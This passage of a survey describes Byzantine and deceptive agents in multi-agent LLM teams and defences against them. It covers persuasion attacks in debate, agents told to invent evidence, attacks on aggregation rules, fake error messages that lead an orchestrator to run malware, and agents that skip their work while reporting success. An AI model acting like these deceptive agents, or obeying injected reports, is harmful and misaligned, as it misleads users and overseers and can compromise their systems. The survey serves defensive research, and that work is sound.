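On a partly connected network, each agent can filter only the values it receives, and the classical conditions also depend on which agents can message which. Anand and Pappas tested one such network, which met the conditions for up to four liars. With four or fewer liars, its agents mostly agreed even without the filter, so it added little.

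### Stronger models without an attacker

Newer models are much better at reaching agreement. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, asked groups of 36 agents to agree unanimously on red or blue within 50 rounds. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices. Half the agents would earn £0.20 if the group chose red and £0.15 if it chose blue, and the amounts were reversed for the other half. No agent earned anything unless the whole group agreed.

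OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, while six older open models reached agreement in only 2 of 1,080 games under the same six conditions. Across all their games, including conditions that GPT-5.6 Sol did not play, the open models agreed in 165 of 2,160. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the majority of its neighbours more closely than the open models did, held out for its preferred colour less often, and told its neighbours about parts of the network that those neighbours could not see.

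Agreement still depended on the topology. In a network of nine tightly connected groups of four agents, each group linked to the next, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange messages and in none when they could not. Each group can settle on its own colour, which leaves the network divided even though every agent is following its local majority.

These games had no Byzantine agents, so they do not show how a stronger model would cope with one. The stronger model's readiness to follow the majority might help in a group with one conspicuous dissenter, but it could be a weakness if several liars surrounded an honest agent. Jones and colleagues warn that low stubbornness may be undesirable in other settings, such as a group of misaligned agents.

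*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models on staffing plans made up of three numbers, also with no attacker. Each of four agents knew one private fact about the coming week, and the group's decision for each number was the median of the agents' proposals. Nobody told the agents to agree. All agents ended within one worker of each other in 223 of 240 runs when they shared explanations, compared with 21 when they shared only numbers.

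The task also shows a problem with filters that keep a group within the range of its first proposals. Suppose a shift normally needs ten workers, and each of four agents knows a different reason to add two. All four first propose 12, so they agree immediately, but the right number is 18. A filter would give them no reason to move, and if one agent added up all the facts and proposed 18, the filter would discard its answer as extreme. Gao's tasks included staffing roles like this, in which the correct number lay outside the range of the first estimates. For such decisions, validity should not require the answer to lie between honest members' opening proposals.

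### Plans, verdicts and written answers

Agreement on a whole plan can fail for much the same reason as the vote to stop. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties negotiate a project with five issues and four options for each, which gives 1,024 packages. A package needs four of the five votes to pass. One party secretly wants no deal, so all four honest parties must accept. Each honest party has private priorities and should refuse any package that scores below its minimum. Every game has a few packages that all four could accept, usually eight to ten in the main setting.

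In that setting, two of the honest parties had instructions to bargain hard. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in 47.0% of games, Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini in about 95% each. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in about two thirds of those deals at least one party had accepted less than its minimum, so a high agreement rate does not guarantee valid deals. Sarker and colleagues ran no games without the blocker, so the share of failures it caused is unknown.

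The agents then scored one another's trustworthiness after each game and carried the scores into the next. By the fifth game, Gemini and Grok agents ranked the blocker as the least trustworthy party in at least 82.5% of their assessments. The scores alone did not significantly increase agreement. When the agents also received advice on how to use them, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points, while Gemini benefited much less.

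In about 90% of Gemini's failures in the main setting, some honest party had proposed a package that every honest party could accept, but it failed because one hard bargainer rejected it along with the blocker. That bargainer usually knew who the blocker was, but almost never recognised that its own vote was decisive because the blocker was certain to vote no. A developer could have a program point this out to the agents before each vote, although nobody has tested that here.

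Voting rules can also let lying agents change the outcome when the choice is a simple verdict. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, had ten agents, two of them Byzantine, judge claims about the climate. On one claim, five honest agents answered that the evidence was insufficient and three that it supported the claim. The two Byzantine agents voted with the three, which produced a five-to-five tie. The published tie-breaking rule favoured "support", so the verdict of only three of the eight honest agents won.

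Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed this case. A full guarantee needs a lead of three, because the winning verdict would then still be ahead without the two liars' votes. The stricter rule improves validity but reduces liveness, because the agents reach a decision less often. On 50 claims, they reached a decision 90% of the time under the original rule and 72% under the stricter one. When the liars could read the honest answers before voting, the stricter rule lowered the rate from 92% to 64%.

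Agents give written reasons for their verdicts, and it is hard to tell which reasons are extreme. Xu and colleagues tried using a sentence encoder, which places texts with similar meanings close together, to accept only explanations that were close enough to one another. They tested it against agents that gave the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning. One honest explanation in ten lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the group, while typical corrupted ones lay between 0.58 and 0.85 radians from it. Any limit loose enough to keep most of the honest explanations would also admit most of the corrupted ones.

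Counting the words each explanation shared with the others detected corrupted explanations better than the encoder did. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest explanations, the word check caught 38% to 80% of corrupted ones, depending on the attack, while the encoder caught at most 8%. A lying agent that knew about the check might evade it by copying the group's vocabulary. In a small pilot, a stricter output format reduced the variation among honest explanations by a factor of about 20, which should make filtering easier. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so the distances between explanations may differ for current models.

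A filter can avoid measuring distance if agents can judge the answers themselves. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards a fixed number of the lowest that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The main test with a recent model put four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents with three Byzantine ones on competition mathematics. The honest majority was right on 93.3% of problems with this filter, but on only 10.0% with a method from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that gives more weight to confident answers, because the Byzantine agents claimed complete confidence.

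Three liars among seven agents is well beyond the classical limit, but the honest agents could check mathematical answers themselves, an advantage not built into that limit. The attack was also simple, since the liars just sent wrong answers generated by a weaker model. The honest agents had solved every problem before any discussion, so they would have done better to ignore their neighbours. The filter contained most of the damage from talking to liars, but each agent made 13 model calls over six rounds, compared with one call to answer alone.

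## Debating and combining answers when some agents mislead

Agents can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In most of the number games in the previous section, the agents only had to agree on any value that an honest agent had proposed. Other questions have a right answer that no agent knows for certain, such as whether a contract obliges a company to pay a disputed invoice. A team combines several answers to such a question because the result should be right more often than a single answer, but a misleading member can cancel that gain.

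Teams pool answers in two main ways. In a debate, every agent answers, reads the others' arguments and may revise its own answer over several rounds. The team then usually takes a majority vote. In the other approach, the agents answer separately and a manager combines their answers using an aggregation rule.

### Persuasion in debates

In a plain vote, a liar controls only its own vote. If two of three agents are right, the right answer wins whatever the third agent does. If the agents debate before voting, the liar can persuade one of the honest agents to switch, and the wrong answer then wins two to one.

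In an example from *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three GPT-3.5 agents were asked why C programs are prone to buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Both honest agents first gave the right answer, that some standard functions do not check the length of a text. The adversary blamed a missing check on external memory. In the next round, one honest agent switched to the adversary's answer because it seemed more general.

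The main experiment used three agents, one of them an adversary, and three rounds of debate. The researchers gave the adversary a wrong answer and reminded it each round to defend that answer. They used 100 questions from each of four sets, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and US Supreme Court cases, with five repetitions. The adversary lowered the accuracy of the final vote by between 10% and almost 40%.

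Part of that loss is the adversary's own vote. But the adversary already votes for the wrong answer in the first round, so the change between the first and last rounds mostly reflects the discussion. The table gives this change in percentage points.

| Model | Misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
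| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

All the models tested are now old. GPT-4o was the only one whose agents agreed with the adversary less at the end of the discussion than at the start, and the discussion made its team more accurate on two sets of questions. But when the adversary drafted several arguments and another model picked the most convincing, the team's 2.6-point accuracy gain on questions about misconceptions became a 5-point loss.

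In tests of up to nine rounds on the misconception questions, longer debates did not bring agents that had adopted the wrong answer back to the right one. Larger teams, with up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still dropped by a similar proportion from round to round. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped with most models, but not all.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report much the same pattern. A single persuasive agent lowered accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, nor did simple warnings. They also found that choosing the best of several drafts and looking up documents, both common ways to improve a model's answers, can strengthen an attack. The documents made false arguments more credible even when the search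 returned poor material.

Repeated persuasion can also sway a model that resists at first. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o answered only 27.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, under sustained misleading persuasion. It also found that newer open models were increasingly inclined to agree with whoever was talking to them. Making agents refuse to change their answers would not solve this, because they would also reject valid corrections.

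An honest agent can mislead a debate in the same way. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* (2026) counted how often one model's reasoning changed another's verdict, with no attacker present. Grok 4.20 Fast changed a Qwen model's verdict 324 times and revised its own in only 1.3% of cases, although it was among the least accurate of the three models. A team that tracks only which agents change others' verdicts cannot tell such an agent from an adversary.

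In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, an advisor gives a team leader wrong solutions. The leader's standard instructions include a warning about misleading advice. Whether the leader rejected the advice depended heavily on the wording of those instructions, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even the agents' names.

### One deceptive agent in a layered team

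Some teams combine features of both methods. In a mixture of agents, several agents answer separately, a second layer reads those answers and writes improved ones, and a final agent merges the results. The agents don't vote, and information flows in only one direction. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a team with two layers of three agents each and one final agent.

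Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open questions on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. After an adjustment for answer length, Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of comparisons alone and 49.2% as the final agent of the team. The researchers then told one second-layer agent to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. The team's score fell to 37.9%, so one deceptive agent out of seven removed the whole gain from working as a team.

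That agent ran on Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the team, so the team had also lost its best honest contributor. A reading test separates the effect of deception from the effect of losing a contributor. Each agent in the first two layers saw part of a long passage, and the final agent saw none of it. One deceptive agent cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that the final agent's model scored alone. When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive agent's text, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points across four versions of the test, even though this also removed its part of the passage. The agent would therefore have done much less harm by staying silent. The test does exaggerate the danger, because the final agent could not check what it read.

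The position of the deceptive agents also mattered. With Llama 3.1 70B as the final agent and the full passage available to the others, three deceptive agents in the first layer reduced accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer, closer to the final answer, reduced it only to 64.2%. The second-layer agents had read honest answers first, which made their own arguments less deceptive. When the researchers hid those answers from them, deceptive agents closer to the end did more damage.

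Larger final models withstood deception better on the reading test, but on the open questions deception reduced performance by about the same amount at every model size.

The effective defence that needs the least computation compares the three second-layer texts. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the texts into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 50.2% and the reading score to 82%. But splitting three texts into two clusters always leaves one alone, so the method discards an answer even when every agent is honest.

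### Attacks on the manager's rule

Wang and colleagues tested teams in which agents never see one another's answers. A manager splits the task into subtasks, sends each to a group of ten agents with the same role, and combines their answers into one. This prevents agents from persuading one another, but they can still mislead the manager.

The attacker controls only its own agents' answers. It tries either to keep the aggregation rule from returning the true answer to a subtask (an untargeted attack) or to make the rule return a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Broadly, the attacker refines its false answers by testing them repeatedly on its own imitation of the manager.

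The researchers ran 100 tasks in each of five fields: education, finance, healthcare, law and news. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and reference answers, and Claude Opus 5 checked the answers. The agents ran on a random mix of six recent models. Each team had four groups, and the attacker controlled two of the ten agents in one group.

Five existing rules for combining answers were all vulnerable to attack. Under one, the manager's language model summarizes the answers, and under another it does the same after a detector has removed suspected prompt injections. Two rules select the answer with the highest confidence score, and the last uses separate evaluators. The best-informed attacker knew the honest answers, the rule and the manager's model, and its success rate reached 1.00 against some rules. When the manager summarized the answers to news tasks, an attacker who knew none of this still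 caused a wrong final answer in 61% of tasks, and the wrong answer the attacker had chosen in 49%.

A manager that summarizes the debate has to read the arguments, so a liar can persuade the manager much as it would persuade another debater. Using confidence scores gives an advantage to a liar that sounds certain. A detector of planted instructions may miss a false answer that contains no instruction.

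### Choosing the answer closest to the others

SecMAS, the defence from Wang and colleagues, measures how similar each answer is in meaning to the others and ignores how convincing it is. It looks for an answer that is close in meaning to many others, because text has no highest or lowest values that a filter could trim, as it can with numbers.

Suppose *m* agents answer and at most *f* of them are malicious. The rule converts every answer *k* into an embedding *e*ₖ and computes the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The score of answer *k* is

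*S*(*k*) = Σ cos(*e*ₖ, *e*ₗ),

where the sum covers the *m* − *f* − 2 other answers most similar to *k*. The manager adopts the answer with the highest score.

For example, five agents decide whether a company must pay a disputed invoice, and one of them may be malicious. Each answer then has 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours. Four honest agents answer that the company must pay (answers A to D). The malicious agent argues that another clause cancels the debt (answer E). The similarities are invented.

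| | A | B | C | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 1.82 |
| B | 0.92 | – | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.78 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 | – | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.50 | – | 0.95 |

A's score is 0.92 + 0.90 = 1.82, so the manager adopts A. E scores only 0.95 because it has no close neighbours, no matter how persuasive its argument is.

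If D were a second attacker that sent an exact copy of E, E would have one perfect neighbour, but its score would also count a second. The total would be 1.00 + 0.45 = 1.45, which is too low to win. If the developer had set *f* to 2, only one neighbour would count, and the two identical lies would win with a score of 1.00. With a group of five, the developer can therefore plan for only one liar.

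Setting *f* too low is also dangerous in larger groups. When Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS with two malicious agents among ten, it was vulnerable with *f* set to 1 but worked with settings from 2 to 4. They recommend *f* = *m*/2 − 1 for a group of *m* agents, or 4 for a group of ten, when the developer does not know how many are malicious. The higher settings hardly affected normal performance.

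The best-informed attacker, who tailored the attack to SecMAS, caused a wrong final answer in 5 of 500 tasks and never got the team to give the attacker's chosen answer. Without an attack, teams using SecMAS scored between 0.88 and 0.90 in the five fields, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the other rules, and the differences were not statistically significant. These scores don't reflect the largest drawback of all the rules, which is that they need ten answers to each subtask. The extra answers give some protection under any rule, since the attack always succeeded when a malicious agent was the only agent in its group.

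### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues also proved two guarantees for SecMAS. Both assume that honest answers lie close to the true one. More precisely, for some constant *σ* and every *ε* between 0 and 1, an honest answer's similarity to the truth exceeds 1 − *ε* with probability greater than 1 − exp(−*ε*²/2*σ*²). A smaller *σ* means more reliable agents. Let

*C* = 1 + 2√[(*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1)].

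Then, with probability greater than 1 − *m* exp(−*ε*²/2*σ*²), the similarity of the selected answer to the truth exceeds 1 − *C*²*ε*. This holds even if the selected answer is malicious, because a malicious answer can be selected only if it is close to honest answers, which are close to the truth.

For five answers and one attacker, *C* = 3. If *σ* = 0.02 and *ε* = 0.05, each honest answer has a similarity above 0.95 with a probability of about 96%. The selected answer is guaranteed only a similarity above 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.55, with a probability of about 78%.

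The other guarantee limits how close the selected answer can come to the attacker's chosen one. If *c* is the similarity between the true answer and the chosen one, then, with the same probability, the selected answer's similarity to the chosen one stays below

*c* + 2*C*√[*ε*(1 − *c*)] − *C*²*ε*.

With *C* = 3, *c* = 0.3 and a very strict *ε* of 0.01, this limit is 0.71.

These guarantees probably do not explain the experimental results. Without an attack, the final answers' average similarity to the reference answers was only 0.80 to 0.84. If honest answers to subtasks were about that close to the truth, *ε* would have to be at least 0.16. For ten agents and two attackers, the lower limit would then be about −0.6, which even unrelated texts would satisfy. The tests are better evidence for SecMAS than the theorem is. Both guarantees also apply to one subtask at a time and do not cover how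 the manager combines the subtasks.

### When similarity misleads

SecMAS never checks an answer against the contract. Suppose A, B and C all misread the same clause and only D is right. SecMAS still selects A's answer, with or without an attacker, because the three mistaken answers support one another. The guarantee excludes this case by assuming that honest answers are close to the truth. Using different models makes shared errors less likely, and Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as the pool grew from two models to eight.

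An attacker can also exploit a disagreement among honest agents. If A and B make the same error while C and D are right, the attacker can repeat the error. A and B then have two close neighbours each, while C and D have only one each.

The rule can also fail when honest agents are all right but express themselves very differently, as they might when asked for a strategy. Suppose the similarities between honest answers are now as follows:

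| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| B | – | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| C | – | – | 0.54 |

The attacker writes an answer that combines parts of every honest answer with a false conclusion. Its similarities to A, B, C and D are 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.66. It scores 0.72 + 0.70 = 1.42. The best honest answer, B, scores 0.72 + 0.60 = 1.32, and more than half of that comes from its similarity to the attacker's answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SecMAS may remain vulnerable when honest answers vary widely, as the honest explanations of climate verdicts did in the previous section.

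Small falsehoods may be harder to stop than the experiment suggests. Wang and colleagues chose target answers that were far from the truth, and their method for improving untargeted attacks rewarded answers that were further from it. Both choices favour a defence that looks for outliers. An answer that matches the honest ones except for one wrong figure could have a very similar embedding, and the manager would adopt it whole. For the invoice team, a report that omits one supplier might look typical.

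### Judging content instead of similarity

A defence that judges answers by their content could, in principle, favour a lone right answer over several similar wrong ones. In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) apply this approach to debates, using a small Qwen model trained on more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad messages from simulated attacks. In each round, every protected agent uses the model to score the messages it receives, then ignores the *k* lowest-scoring agents for the rest of the debate, so one bad message can end an agent's influence.

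Feng and Pan tested teams of five honest and three malicious agents on six sets of questions. Under an attack based on persuasion, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the third round. The training data did not include AutoInject, the error-inserting method described earlier, but accuracy under that attack still rose from 74% to 86%. Teams with no attacker scored 97% to 98%. The scoring made each round about 5% longer.

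The paper's abstract reports detection close to 100% within two rounds, but the paper's comparison with other defences gives 86% to 92%. The detector wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones. If these errors were independent, a third to a half of debates would lose at least one of the five honest agents, and 25% to 36% would keep at least one of the three attackers. The rule also excludes *k* agents in every debate, even when there is no attacker.

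*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer independently and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores affect this median much less than they can affect an average. The system then selects the answer with the best combined score.

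In one example with eight honest evaluators, the method chose a correct answer even after Jo and Park added six malicious ones. It failed with seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority. The malicious worker in these tests was easy to spot because its answers contained advertisements and altered numbers.

On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. But Jo and Park did not run those votes. They assumed that the leader always proposes an answer about a third or halfway down the evaluators' ranking, which puts voting at a disadvantage. The evaluators were also not very reliable. In the printed example, they gave one wrong answer 83.0 points out of 100 and one right answer 55.6.

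The geometric median protects the team from evaluators that lie, but it does little when honest evaluators believe the same false answer. Wang and colleagues attacked DecentLLMs using only malicious workers. Even when the researchers had designed the false answers to beat a different rule, the team's final answer was wrong in 49% to 56% of tasks.

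## Coordinators that change the plan on a malicious agent's report

An orchestrator decides what the team does next, whereas a manager that combines answers only decides which answer to adopt. To make that decision, the orchestrator often has to rely on reports from the agents it supervises. If the coder in the invoice team reports that the payment records are missing, the planner has to find another source, give the work to another agent or stop. A malicious coder can therefore use a false report to redirect agents it has no authority to command.

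### Why plans have to change

An orchestrator often can't write a complete plan in advance, because it learns where the data is or which tool is broken only after work begins. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper on prompt injection, argues that general-purpose agents need to replan for this reason, and that researchers must make replanning secure.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents from Microsoft in which an orchestrator directs a web browser, a file reader, a coder and a terminal that runs code. The orchestrator first lists known facts and educated guesses, then writes a plan. Before each step it answers five questions: whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. A counter rises when the team loops or stalls.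 Once it passes two, the orchestrator considers what went wrong and writes a new plan. The agents' replies feed into all five answers, so a false reply can redirect the team even without a new plan.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that an attacker can exploit a coordinator's reliance on agents' reports even if every agent is honest. The attack, called control-flow hijacking, changes which agents the coordinator calls and what it asks them to do. In one example, a user asks the team to display a file. The file contains a fake error message saying that the reader lacks permission and must run the file as a program to get a key. The agent that reads the file passes this message on, the coordinator takes it for a genuine status report, and another agent runs the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

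The tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, which are now old. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user directly asked it to, but with Magentic-One's orchestrator it ran the code in 97% of trials when a local file contained the fake error. Ordinary prompt injections almost never worked. The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64% for attacks through a web page, but the web and local-file averages seem to be swapped for AutoGen, the framework that includes Magentic-One. Averaging the results for individual models gives web-page success rates of 67% to 77% across AutoGen's three orchestrators.

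One agent's refusal did not always protect the team. In one run, the coder refused to write the malicious program, so the file reader wrote one with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent then ran the program.

### Trust between agents

These attacks may work because models scrutinise messages from other agents less than text from outside. In July 2025, *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues) tested whether agents with terminal access could be made to install malware, using 18 models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A direct request worked on 17 models, hidden text in a document on 15, and a request from another agent on all 18.

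A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware at least once across six prompts, each tried up to three times, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that models always obeyed. However, one version of the request worked on all 18 models.

These results are fairly weak evidence that models place special trust in peers. Only three models resisted the document but obeyed the agent. The receiving agent's sole job was to carry out its caller's instructions, so it may have obeyed because of its role rather than because a peer was asking. In a follow-up with three models, the agent's only tool was ping, a program that tests a network connection. A malicious command could still reach the tool through a direct request or a document, but not through a request from another agent, because the receiving agent extracted the network address and ignored the rest. When the tool was a file-search program that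 can also launch other programs, the attack through a peer worked on all three models.

Newer orchestrators also trust subordinates too much. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 16 combinations of model and agent software. Each orchestrator had four subordinates, one of which had a risky goal. When another subordinate contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still followed the risky one's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6% of cases with the coding software OpenCode. This failure occurred in only 760 of 27,826 runs, partly because contradicting evidence often never arrived.

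Orchestrators obtained the risky agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when subordinates' displayed names truthfully showed which ones belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, and in 74.6% when the names were false. The names may not explain the whole difference, because the mix of models also changed in the paper's printed examples. When contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came later.

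### A benchmark for malicious reports

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of secure replanning. It assumes that the attacker controls one subordinate, including what it reports and when, and that the orchestrator, planner, tools and security policies are trustworthy. The attacker may try to gain forbidden capabilities, send data to the wrong agent, add or delete steps, or keep the team replanning forever. The threat model excludes false results and the misuse of tools that an agent is allowed to use.

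Existing benchmarks did not require replanning, so Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that the user's request does not mention. In five tasks, a tool or agent fails. For example, the team has to extract data from 12 invoices, but the usual document reader is broken. Five others, such as repairing a program where each fix exposes another error, need steps that nobody could foresee. In the remaining four, the data is in an unexpected place or format. One revenue figure, for instance, appears only on an investor web page.

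They also wrote 14 aims for the attacker. Eight concern the integrity of the work, such as replacing the user's task, deleting database records or ending the job early. Two concern confidentiality, such as running a planted script that sends files to an outside address. Four concern availability, such as locking the database. For 13 of the aims, the malicious agent puts an instruction in its reply. For the remaining one, it skips its work and hides that it did so.

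The benchmark has 164 of the 196 possible pairings of task and aim, because some tasks lack the agents or resources that some aims need. Five runs of each pairing gave 820 attacks per system and model, and five honest runs of each task added 70 runs without an attack. The malicious agent was always the file reader, because every task uses it. A compromised coder, which can write its own programs, might do more damage.

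Mallick and colleagues compared their system, Kaer, with the undefended Magentic-One and with ControlValve, a defence that Triedman and colleagues later designed with another researcher. Before work begins, ControlValve uses a language model to write a map of which agents may act in which order and a set of rules for each step. Every call must then fit the map and pass a model's check against the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a rule that is too loose leaves a gap for the whole task. Overly strict rules block steps that become necessary only later.

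### How Kaer repairs a plan

Kaer lets an agent report what went wrong but not what the team should do about it. The user submits a task and a list of capabilities that the team may use, such as reading files or querying a database. A register records what each agent can do and which agents may receive its output. The planner, a language model, writes a sequence of subtasks, and the orchestrator accepts the plan only if it passes four checks:

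- Each agent offers the capabilities that its subtask uses.
- The user has allowed those capabilities.
- Each result goes only to agents that may receive it.
- Every result except the last feeds a later subtask.

Agents never see the whole plan, and while they work, a gateway between them and their tools blocks any call outside the current subtask's capabilities. The gateway applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the powers its current job requires.

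An agent ends its subtask by reporting either success, with a result, or failure, with one or more reasons from a fixed list of 13. Only the gateway can report one of these, that an agent never replied, which leaves 12 for the agent, such as a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. An agent can therefore send at most 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 different failure reports. The planner never reads anything the agent has written, since free text could contain any instruction.

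The planner can then change unfinished work using seven operations.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs the subtask again unchanged |
| Revise directive | Gives the subtask a new instruction |
| Rescope | Changes the capabilities it may use |
| Reassign | Gives it to another agent |
| Insert | Adds a subtask |
| Prune | Removes a subtask |
| Rewire | Adds or removes a link that passes one subtask's result to another |

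Each reason comes with suggested repairs, but the planner may choose others. The orchestrator applies the repair to a copy of the plan and repeats the four checks. If the repair needs a capability that the user has not allowed, the orchestrator asks the user. After a fixed number of failures, the task ends without a result.

In an example adapted from Mallick and colleagues, the invoice team also has a file reader and a database agent. In subtask 1, the file reader extracts the invoices. In subtask 2, a malicious coder must match them with payments, but nobody has supplied the payment records. The coder's goal is to get the team to run a planted script that sends the team's passwords to an outside address. If the coder could write freely, it might claim that the script produces the missing records.

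In Kaer, the coder can report only that an input is missing. The planner inserts a new subtask 2, in which the database agent exports the payment records, and the coder's work becomes subtask 3. The planner also makes the export an input to subtask 3, because the plan would fail the fourth check if no later step used it. The orchestrator confirms that the database agent can read payments, that the user allows this, and that the coder may receive the result. The database agent then starts work, and the script is never added to the plan.

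### Blocked attacks and unfinished tasks

The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed and the percentage of tasks that teams completed when every agent was honest. Terra is another model in the GPT-5.6 family.

| System | Blocked, Sol | Blocked, Terra | Completed, Sol | Completed, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3 | 88.0 | 64.3 | 65.7 |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 75.7 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 60.0 |
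| ControlValve | 69.8 | 80.4 | 54.3 | 34.3 |
| ControlValve without rules | 42.2 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 68.6 |
| Magentic-One | 35.0 | 47.8 | 91.4 | 78.6 |

Compared with the undefended Magentic-One, Kaer reduced the attacker's success rate from 65.0% to 7.7% with Sol and from 52.2% to 12.0% with Terra. But its completion rate for honest tasks was lower, by 27 percentage points with Sol and 13 with Terra.

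The fixed list of reasons accounts for only part of the drop in task completion. With Sol, completion was 17 points lower for the free-text version of Kaer than for Magentic-One, and the fixed list lowered it by another 10. With Terra, the fixed list did not lower completion. Kaer completed the same eight of the 14 tasks with both models and made little progress on the other six. Most of those six depended on something an agent learned during the work, such as the location of a data source, which the agent could not report using any reason on the list.

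Kaer's advantage over ControlValve is less certain for honest tasks than for security. With Sol, Kaer completed 45 of 70 runs and ControlValve completed 38, but this gap could be due to chance because there were only 14 different tasks. The gap was much larger with Terra, where Kaer completed 46 runs and ControlValve completed 24. With a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kaer completed fewer runs than ControlValve (29 vs. 38) and blocked about the same share of attacks (79.9% vs. 78.7%).

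The two defences also have different weaknesses. With Sol, ControlValve stopped nearly every attempt to run a planted script or alter the database, because it checks each instruction against its rules before an agent receives it. This check cannot catch the orchestrator leaving an agent out, because there is then no instruction to check. When the malicious agent claimed that a necessary colleague was unreliable, ControlValve's team left the colleague out in 80% of runs, compared with 54% for the undefended team and 0% for Kaer's team.

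The benchmark omits task completion under attack, an important measure for a team with a shared objective. It counts an attack as blocked whenever the attacker's aim fails, even if the user gets no useful result. Mallick and colleagues measured task completion only with honest agents, so nobody knows how often Kaer delivers the right result during an attack. A malicious agent could keep reporting failures until the team runs out of repairs, which would end the replanning loop but leave the user with nothing. None of the benchmark's 14 attacker aims covers this case.

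They also describe an attack they did not test. A malicious agent that knows the list of reasons could repeatedly report that an input is missing, and the planner might then send it other agents' results. The security policies and the limit on repairs restrict how much it could collect.

### False results reported as success

Kaer's orchestrator accepts any result that an agent labels a success, and most of the successful attacks exploited this. In some of these attacks, the file reader's result contained an instruction, which a later agent carried out with its own permissions. The attacker locked the database this way in 20% of the relevant runs with Sol.

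In the most effective attack with both GPT models, the file reader skipped its work and reported that it was done, which required no planted instruction. With Sol, 34% of runs with this attack ended in an undetected wrong answer. The same attack never worked against Magentic-One with Sol, because Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply. Shielding the planner from agents' text blocks one route for attack but also prevents the planner from using that text to check their work.

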